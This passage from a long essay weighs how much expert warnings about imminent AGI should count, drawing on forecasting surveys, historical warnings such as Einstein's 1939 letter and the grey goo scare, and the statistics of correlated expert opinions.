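Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected some of tech leaders' predictions with specific dates in 2025. Musk had said late in 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. It wasn't, at least not across the range of things people can do, so he was wrong, as he had been with his 2014 warning. Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction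 has until the end of 2027 to come true, and it seems much less absurd now than it would have to researchers in 2022.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

AI researchers have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 they thought that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they revised their estimate to 2025, but AI could perhaps already do it and certainly could by 2024.

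Their revisions to the date of AGI are evidence of the same error. Forecasters who use evidence well can't know in advance which way their next revision will go, because if they knew, they would revise immediately. Their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year. But the surveys' date for all tasks moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, then to 2047 and 2042. Three moves in the same direction aren't very surprising by themselves, since they would happen a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.

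The passing of time makes them more surprising. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a median that was 45 years away in 2016 would still have been 45 years away in 2024, in 2069. The actual median in 2024 was 27 years earlier than that. Unless the 2024 respondents were a very different group, AI had improved much faster than researchers had expected.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. The institute checked in 2025 which predictions had come due and how accurate they were. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters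 about 10%. With only four closely related questions, one wrong belief about the speed of AI could have skewed a group's forecasts on all of them. Across every subject in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

That check is also the best available test of whether accurate short-range forecasters share a view of the long range. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the questions that had come due and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. A listener therefore can't settle the argument about extinction by adopting the view of the people who did best on the near-term questions. The test covered danger, not dates for AGI, but the gap between Samotsvety and the other superforecasters is a reason to expect the same result for dates. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and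 with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

| Group | Latest estimate of AGI | What counts as AGI | Usual error so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2042 (asked in 2024) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Too slow |
| People working on AGI | No recent survey of their own; some say before 2030 | Varies | Often too fast |
| Company leaders | 2027 to 2030 | Usually unclear | Too fast |
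| Superforecasters | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Better than top professionals at every mainly non-physical job | Too slow, by more than specialists |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | Four tests, one of them physical | Far too slow until about 2022, unclear since |

"Too slow" in the last column refers to milestones and revisions, since we don't yet know when AGI will arrive. The researchers' errors don't prove that 2042 is too late, because someone can underestimate both how quickly AI learns to write code and how much is left to do afterwards. Still, it would be hard to find a group outside the industry that was surprised by how slowly AI improved between 2022 and 2026.

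### What a warning from each group is worth

A group's usual error affects how much its members' warnings should change a listener's estimate. The figures below are invented, but they follow the groups' track records. Company leaders tend to say AGI is near whether or not it is, and superforecasters tend to say it is far. As before, the listener starts by putting the chance that AGI will arrive within five years at 10%.

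| Speaker | Says "near" if near | Says "near" if far | After hearing "near" | After hearing "far" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company leader | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecaster | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

A company leader's statement that AGI is near is almost no evidence that it is, though an unexpected statement that it is far off would deserve attention. Superforecasters' doubts that AGI is near are weak evidence, because they also underestimated earlier AI progress. But if a clear majority of them moved to dates within five years, that would be a strong reason to think AGI was near. As of spring 2026, they hadn't done so.

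Warnings about AI are common even among ordinary AI researchers who expect a long wait for human-level AI. In the 2024 survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, although the combined answers put human-level AI in 2042 at the earliest. The median estimate of that danger rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the date moved by only five years. A researcher who says that AI could be catastrophic is therefore expressing a fairly normal opinion, which has little bearing on the next five years. When a researcher gives a much earlier date than colleagues do and can point to the result that changed their estimate, that is better evidence.

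People cite Metaculus's forecast date for AGI in support of warnings. The date deserves some weight as a summary of what interested amateurs and forecasters believe, but less as an estimate of when AGI will arrive, given how far it moved in four years.

Predictions by people who build the most capable models are harder to judge, because these people have the best view of what is coming but also strongly tend to expect too much. 80,000 Hours counts company leaders among those who were most right about recent progress, even though they were too optimistic. Their claims deserve more weight the shorter the range. They may already have seen an early version of next year's model when they predict what it will be able to do, but when they say that AGI is four years away, they are relying on the same guesses about missing abilities as everyone else.

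## Whether past warnings came shortly before the technology

Forecasters' track records on AI go back only a few years, but people have warned about dangerous technologies for much longer. In several of the older cases, we know how long the technology took to arrive, or that it still hasn't arrived.

### From moonshine to a chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected useful power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". His reason was that physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them and, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains, speeding up the protons took more energy than the collisions released. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was judging by the means and knowledge of the time, and Niels Bohr and Albert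 Einstein agreed with him. A biography quotes a less cautious statement, that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls thinking of a way around the problem while crossing a street. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus without being fired at high speed. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more, and a large enough mass would keep reacting by itself. Eighty rounds of doubling turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

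Szilard understood how a chain reaction could work but didn't know which element would sustain one. He suspected beryllium, which looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise it. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, calls him "a relative unknown" in nuclear physics, which was no doubt part of the reason. In 1934 he began applying for patents on the chain reaction, and he assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938, after more failures, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, dates the discovery of uranium fission by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann to the next day.

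Szilard saw at once that uranium might be the element he needed for a chain reaction. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Enrico Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work with neutrons, to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi pressed him, and Fermi put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

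Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement retells this exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. It's a good story about how to act on a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Someone with Szilard's policy will be alarmed at almost any odds, so his alarm wasn't a sign of a high probability either.

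On the afternoon of 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn used a gram of radium, which Szilard had rented with borrowed money, to show that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group and a French group found the same thing at about the same time.

### The letter that Einstein signed

At first the specialists warned officials themselves, without success. Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939, in language that Anderson thinks was too cautious. Afterwards, one of the Navy's advisers phoned a physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

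In July 1939, Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein. They wanted him to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Belgian Congo, which had large amounts of it. Einstein had once compared the search for usable nuclear energy to "shooting in the dark at scarce birds", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and Szilard says Einstein had never heard of a possible chain reaction before this visit. Einstein understood it quickly. They soon decided to send a letter to President Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one.

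*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (1939), reproduced by PBS, is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It describes a chain reaction as "almost certain" in "the immediate future", but bombs as "conceivable", "much less certain" and perhaps too heavy to carry by air. It also names the researchers, lists the main sources of uranium ore and asks for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists.

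The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, three years and four months after the letter. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg 1993) counts nine years from Rutherford's dismissal to that reactor. The first bomb test came in July 1945, just under six years after the letter. If "imminent" means within five years, only the reactor was imminent when the letter was written, though the bomb missed the cutoff by less than a year. This fits the letter, which treated the reactor as more certain than the bomb.

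Einstein added no evidence of his own to the letter he sent Roosevelt. The letter was as reliable as the experiments and calculations behind it, and his name made the president more likely to read it. This is the best case for listening to a famous outsider, but the specialists who went to see him were the alarmed ones, and Fermi would probably have drafted a calmer letter. The letter was still trustworthy about the chain reaction, whatever Szilard's temperament, because several groups had independently measured the neutrons released by fission.

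The letter may also have helped to bring the bomb about. The US National Archives, in its notes to *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, gives it the usual credit for launching what became the Manhattan Project. Anderson and Szilard describe a much slower start. The government formed a committee, and at a meeting an Army officer said that wars are won by morale rather than weapons, then promised $6,000 by Anderson's account or $2,000 by Szilard's. Szilard says that from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. The "all-out" effort began only in December 1941, after better results and information from Britain. Still, if the letter had any effect, it brought the bomb closer, so counting it as a warning that foresaw the bomb would credit it with predicting something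 it may have helped to cause.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 eleven American biologists warned about experiments they could already do with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli* for such work, and *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria.

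Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* the year before. Paul Berg, who led the group, had not taken his own experiments further after a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that tumour genes could get into gut bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other laboratories were by then asking for materials to do the experiment Berg had given up two years earlier, and Berg said he was "really shocked."

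The signatories probably wouldn't have written this letter if the technique had been decades away. They were reacting to requests from other scientists, which outsiders couldn't see, so their alarm was strong evidence that the experiments were about to happen. It was weaker evidence of harm, and they acknowledged in the letter that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the pause. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. For example, the riskier experiments had to use strains so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. The biologists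 had been right that the technology was near, but they seem to have worried too much about its effects.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

No such experiments supported Eric Drexler's 1986 warning. University of Toronto Magazine describes him as an engineer and futurist who imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves using sunlight and common chemicals, until they had eaten every living thing and left a "grey goo". He expected such machines to follow from "assemblers", devices that would build things atom by atom. According to the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, fifty years could bring more change than all the time since the Middle Ages once such construction started. That claim gives no date for when it would start.

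Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closer to giving a date. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. According to The Register (2000), Joy expected computer chips to keep improving for another 30 years, thought that electronics made from single molecules was becoming practical, and suggested that assemblers would follow within 20 years. That meant about 2020, but nobody had built one by 2026.

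Many specialists thought nobody would ever build an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them around the atom they were trying to place. He also thought that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his design didn't use fingers of that kind, and that living cells already build with molecular precision. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The Society's full report, in July 2004, found no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were trying to make them. The following month, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called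 the grey goo visions "probably wide of the mark".

By then Drexler had revised his own warning. He still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but he now thought that molecular manufacturing didn't need them, according to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler concludes that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering. Neither he nor Smalley has been proved right about feasibility, since the lack of an assembler after forty years could mean either that assemblers are impossible or that they are very hard to make.

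Meanwhile, Drexler recalls in a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, the United States started a multi-billion-dollar national nanotechnology programme in 2001 that, from a distance, his vision seemed to have inspired. But Open Philanthropy explains that the programme's definition of nanotechnology includes carbon nanotubes and other materials that can't be used for the programmable manufacturing he had in mind. Someone who judged his warning by headlines and budgets would have thought his machines were getting closer.

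### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which they reportedly said were at least a decade away. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. A mirror bacterium might escape immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria, because both recognise molecules largely by shape, and it might then spread through people, animals and plants. Chemists had already made some mirror-image proteins, but nobody could make a mirror cell.

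Some of the signatories had been working towards such cells, so the warning came from specialists by any definition. Anyone who took it as a sign that mirror bacteria were imminent would have been contradicting them. They warned early because a field is easier to stop before careers and companies depend on it. If the field does stop, mirror bacteria may never exist, and a list of warnings and dates will not distinguish this case from grey goo, even though this warning will have succeeded and the one about grey goo may have been about something impossible.

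### Early warnings about AI

The first well-known warnings about AI came from leading figures in computing. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, said that machines might come to outthink people. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Only a handful of modern computers existed then, and he clearly did not claim that thinking machines were five years away.

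Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), published his warning in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they should be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He pointed to a draughts program that had recently learned to beat the man who wrote it. He gave no date for anything like AGI.

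Irving Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. The same paper introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good expected the machine to use vast artificial neural networks, as today's leading AI systems do. He was roughly right about the method and wrong about the date, which is some evidence that even a very able specialist can foresee how a technology will work without knowing when it will arrive.

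### What the prompt warnings had in common

| Warning | Who gave it | Date implied | State of the work | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1951 | Specialist | Within a millennium, if ever | A handful of computers | No agreed AGI after 75 years |
| Wiener, 1960 | Mathematician in a related field | None | A program that learned draughts | No agreed AGI after 66 years |
| Good, 1965 | Statistician with experience of early computers | Before 2001 | An outline of a method | Missed |
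| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Famous physicist, for specialists | Chain reaction very soon, bomb uncertain | Neutrons from fission measured | Reactor in 3 years, bomb in 6 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Specialists | Already possible | Working in bacteria | Wide use, few dangers |
| Drexler, 1986 | Engineer who proposed the machines | No definite year | Theory only | Not built after 40 years |
| Joy, 2000 | Computer scientist | About 2020 | Theory, and early molecular electronics | Missed |
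| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Specialists | At least a decade away | Mirror proteins but no cell | Too early to tell |

An expert's fame didn't predict how early the warning came. Einstein was more famous than Berg, but both warned either shortly before the technology arrived or after it did. Turing and Wiener were also eminent, and they warned many decades early.

Naming a path to the device makes a warning only slightly better evidence that the device is near. Drexler had described his machines at length, and in 1934 Szilard had a path that turned out to be correct, except that he didn't know which element to use. Someone else's discovery filled that gap four years later.

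A recent experimental result is a better sign that a technology is near, provided that it settles the step on which everything else depends. Wiener's draughts program and Joy's molecular electronics were real advances, but each left most of the route unexplored. The neutrons detected from uranium in March 1939 removed the main doubt about whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard's case best supports this, because his fears, reputation and understanding of the mechanism barely changed between 1934 and 1939, and the main difference was the uranium result. If he had gone public both times, his first warning would have come more than eight years before the reactor and his second less than four.

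From then on, physicists could also measure how far they had to go. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before:

*k* < 1: the reaction dies out

*k* > 1: the reaction grows

In autumn 1941 Fermi's group measured a *k* of 0.87, which means that after ten generations only about a quarter of the neutrons would be left (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The group knew it needed another 0.13 and knew to look for it in purer materials, a better arrangement and denser uranium. Nobody has a number like this for AGI, though Forethought's *r* comes closest. Its estimated range is too wide to settle whether progress would speed up, and it applies only once AI can already do AI research.

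### Why the table can't give a likelihood ratio

If the reactor counts as the technology in the 1939 letter, two of the seven warnings other than the one about mirror bacteria came either after the technology or no more than five years before it. If the bomb counts instead, only one of the seven did.

Both figures are shares of warnings, but a likelihood ratio also depends on the technologies, near and far, that nobody warned about. Suppose 20 dangerous technologies have been near at some time and two of them (10%) drew warnings. The table has five warnings about technologies that were far off.

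| Far-off technologies that people could have warned about | Share that drew a warning | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1% | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.4 |

The same seven cases are therefore compatible with warnings being strong evidence that a technology is near, no evidence at all, or mild evidence against it. Nobody can say which row is right, because there's no agreed way to count technologies that don't exist. (Does every device in science fiction count?)

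A list of past warnings also leaves out near technologies that nobody warned about. Companies had sold ozone-damaging refrigerant gases for about four decades before chemists warned about them in 1974. Szilard's patent was a sort of warning, but it stayed secret until 1949.

The list is also skewed because people are more likely to remember warnings that came true. H. G. Wells wrote a novel in 1913 that put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, almost exactly right, and a war with atomic bombs in 1956. He did better than Rutherford, who had much more information. Szilard read the novel in 1932 and took it for fiction. People still mention it because it came true, but few could name the novels of that year whose inventions never appeared. If historians remember half the warnings that soon came true and one in twenty of the others, the two hits and five misses on the list imply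 about 4 hits and 100 misses in total, and the success rate falls from 29% to about 4%.

The bias could also be in the other direction, because a spectacular failure such as grey goo is easier to remember than a correct warning about something dull. The choice of cases is also partly arbitrary. Including Musk's 2014 prediction would add another miss. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that prediction could still turn out to be right.

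### Long-range predictions and deference to AI experts

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists, use older predictions in *Making AI Inevitable* to argue that governments defer too readily to AI experts. They begin with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who responded to the 2023 statement on extinction by saying that the loudest alarm came from the developers of AI and that the world must take it seriously. In their view, he made a divided field seem united. They think the experts disagree mainly about how history and technology work, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

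The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge wrote in 1983 that a technological singularity was more certain than how it would be reached. Kurzweil extrapolated from computer chips and predicted the singularity for the mid-2040s. Sceptics have extrapolated too. Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off in an S-shaped curve, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72% of people. In the United States it is about 92%.

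According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who says that AGI is near has to defend three beliefs: that a machine can be intelligent and we could recognise it, that long-run history is regular enough to extrapolate from, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. They want more philosophers, historians and political theorists in the debate. They also warn that belief in AGI can bring it about, because companies and states that think it is inevitable will race to build it first.

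They are right about predictions like those of Adams and Kurzweil, and about the race, which the 1939 letter illustrates on a small scale. But the burden they describe is too heavy for a claim about the next few years. In July 1939 Szilard expected a chain reaction because of neutron measurements and simple calculations about graphite, not a theory of history. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is a few tenfold increases in computing power away needs those increases to happen, not endless exponential growth. Whether they would be enough is mostly a technical question, though nobody can answer it yet. Adding historians wouldn't produce a better date either, because long-range historical forecasting is one of the things experts do worst.

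### Hinton's warnings and Einstein's letter

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) calls Hinton's warnings "akin to" Einstein's 1939 letter. He notes that nobody knew then how realistic the experts' predictions were or how soon they might come true, and he thinks we face similar uncertainty about AGI.

Einstein and Hinton had both doubted that the technology would come soon, changed their minds after a recent result, and had reputations that got them a hearing. But Einstein relied on other people's knowledge, whereas Hinton was a specialist himself. In that respect Hinton is more like Fermi or Szilard, but with fame like Einstein's. His expertise makes his warning more credible, because listeners don't have to wonder who chose the specialists advising him.

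The letter was a better warning about timing than Hinton's. It gave different degrees of confidence for the chain reaction and the bomb, and it relied on a measurement that other laboratories had repeated. Hinton gave his range of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence", and nobody could tell from GPT-4's abilities how much was still missing. Fisher and Severini also cite his remark that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". The remark is more about how bad he expects AGI to be than when he expects it, though a listener can't always separate the two.

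Einstein's letter asked the government to speed up the experiments because Germany might build a bomb first, while Hinton has called for more work on keeping AI under control. If governments follow Hinton's advice, AGI may arrive later than he expects, and the delay will look like a forecasting error.

GPT-4 may turn out to have settled the main doubt for Hinton, as uranium did for Szilard, or to have been a promising candidate that would never have worked, as beryllium was. Szilard was convinced enough by beryllium in 1934 to apply for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction.

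## How much many warnings add to one

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams reported that Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, responded by asking "how many more of the engineers and scientists" at the leading AI companies had to give warnings before Congress regulated the industry. She was treating each warning as additional evidence, which is reasonable if the people giving the warnings judged the evidence separately. If most of them were reacting to the same news or repeating the same colleague, the tenth warning may add almost nothing to the first.

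### How twenty people can count as two

Suppose that n people each estimate something, such as the number of years until AGI, and that they are all equally accurate. Call the variance of each person's error σ², which measures how far off the estimates tend to be. When a listener averages the estimates, some errors cancel out, but an error that everybody shares does not. The correlation between any two people's errors, ρ, measures the sharing. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same one. Then:

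variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For independent people it would be σ² ÷ n. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so a group with a correlation of 0.5 never counts for more than 2 independent people.

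| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Kahn (2012) derives the same expression for experts who give probabilities in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, where it is an exponent on the likelihood ratio. If one warning typically doubles the odds that AGI is near, 20 independent warnings would multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, and a listener who began at 10% would end up almost certain. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 warnings would multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 1.9, or about 3.7, and the same listener would end up at about 29%.

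Kahn also considers two slightly overconfident experts who put the chance of some event at 70% and 80%, and a listener who started at 50%. The listener should settle on 76% if the experts' errors are nearly identical, but on 88% if their errors are independent. The second figure is higher than either expert's own because each expert knows something the other doesn't.

The formula assumes everyone is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Kahn's version also assumes that the experts' opinions follow a bell curve when written as log odds. Real groups are less uniform. Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 people, and adding ten more like them barely changes that figure. But adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with theirs, raises it to 2.0 if the listener gives the outsider nearly as much weight as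 the ten colleagues' average.

Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about the date of AGI are, since that would require past forecasts with known outcomes. The best clue is that AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress after 2022, as one would expect if their errors were strongly correlated. In Kahn's simulations, the method that treated experts as independent got rapidly worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased, while a plain average did about as well as the full model at a correlation of 0.5. A listener who doesn't know how correlated a group's errors are should probably average its probabilities rather than multiply its likelihood ratios.

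People can agree because they share the same errors or because they are all correct, so agreement is not suspicious in itself. A low effective number means that the evidence should be counted fewer times, but it can still be strong. Twenty radiologists who recommend an operation after looking at the same clear scan may count as little more than one, but the patient should still have the operation.

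### Where agreement comes from

People who have never met can make the same mistake if they rely on the same data. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton told CNN in December 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. He expected that within a few years it would handle software projects that need a month of labour. His doubling time is roughly the long-run figure that METR had measured. Someone who had already accounted for METR's figures, and then raised their estimate because Hinton agreed, would have counted the same measurements twice.

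Shared reading has a similar effect. Musk and Coxon had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so their fears come partly from the same philosopher's argument. Talking to one another also has this effect. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites earlier research in which people's predictions became more alike when they could see one another's, which could make the crowd less accurate.

Warnings are most clearly dependent when people defer to others' estimates. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, an October 2022 forum post, Sam Clarke complained that many people reported AI timelines but few had worked out their own. He suspected that people were treating each other's views as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Hearing the same dates repeatedly would then make people too confident in them. He advised anyone who gives a date to say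 whose estimate it is.

A reader of the post had seen this happen in 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those people and traced the claim, through other smart people, back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It would have been a mistake to count these as a dozen separate predictions, but not to believe them, because Hassabis was right. AI reached the milestone about a year later.

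Another reader thought that people often defer without noticing. Someone who hears "AI is N years away because of these technical reasons" may believe that the reasons persuaded them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments.

Clarke's post invited readers to take a survey on whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong did. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI would arrive, and each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest. This short list overstates the variety of views, because Clarke thought that those of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky depended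 on similar assumptions and put them in one cluster. Respondents deferred to Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers less than he had expected.

The survey supports Clarke's suspicion about this community, but not about AI researchers in general. The 91 respondents chose to take part and didn't say how much weight they gave each name. The answer "myself" is also doubtful, because thinking for oneself is fashionable on these forums. One reader admitted he may have given that answer when his view was really a mixture of confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around him, who mostly deferred to Cotra and Kokotajlo.

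Even people who judge independently will look unanimous if a journalist picks them because they agree. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) featured Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and described their estimates of the probability of disaster as "different numbers on the same claim". The five were included because they agreed that superintelligence could kill everyone.

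### Hubinger's number and Hinton's answer

Within a day, two of the five had discussed one of the numbers in that article. On 8 September 2026, Hubinger estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. The next evening Victoria Derbyshire, a BBC presenter, asked Hinton whether he believed this. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives his answer more fully. He said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that an estimate of 1% would be very foolish, and that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate.

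Only Hubinger had given the estimate of about 10%, but by the end of the week it seemed to have three experts behind it. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, mistakenly attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and reported that Hinton had basically agreed with him, when Hinton had only not objected to the number. A reader who had seen both versions could easily have counted three separate estimates, from Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton.

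Hinton's answer would be better evidence if he had proposed the number himself. Asked about 10%, he accepted it, and he might also have accepted 20% or 30%. In 2024 he said that he thought the danger was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His public figure of 10 to 20% was an attempt to take into account the opinions of everyone he knew. That is a modest and sensible way to form an opinion, but it makes him a poor addition to a list that already includes the people he knows. If Hubinger's colleagues and friends are among those people, the list includes their views twice, because Hinton's figure already reflects them.

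His earlier public figures suggest some change. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* quotes a 2023 interview in which he joked that the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100%. Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that in December 2024 he put it at 10 to 20% within thirty years, up from an earlier 10%. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 3.5 to 7% for the first ten years, so accepting 10% for a decade is a moderate increase. But he has also called such percentages "a wild guess", so the increase shouldn't change a listener's view much.

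In the same interview, according to 凤凰网, he now thought the danger was perhaps 10 years away or less, while others thought it would come much sooner. This is more useful on timing because it was at least his own estimate and not a reaction to Hubinger's. According to the article, he didn't explain why it was shorter than his earlier estimates.

### What people sign

The best-known joint warning is the 22-word statement on extinction from 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks on the same scale such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no date or probability. The comparison is even a reason not to read a date into the statement, since governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without believing that either is likely in the next five years.

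People who disagree about nearly everything else can sign a sentence this short. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists the later estimates of several signatories. One thought doom was as likely as not. Kokotajlo said 70% and thought that people below about 20% were being very unreasonable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20%, signed too. The signatures show how many people would accept a claim weak enough for all of them to sign, but not whether any of them accepts a stronger one.

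In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, which it defined as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as CBS News reported. The petition demands much more than the 2023 statement did. It mentions the coming decade as the companies' stated goal, not as the signatories' forecast, so someone who thinks the companies will miss that goal by forty years can sign in good conscience.

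Two more joint documents followed in 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and a paper in September by Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Hinton's name is on at least three of the four, so counting documents means counting him at least three times. One advantage of the September paper over a letter from a single company is that its authors work for rivals or for universities and don't all see the same unpublished results. But co-authors have to agree on a text, so the paper is the outcome of a discussion rather than several separate judgements.

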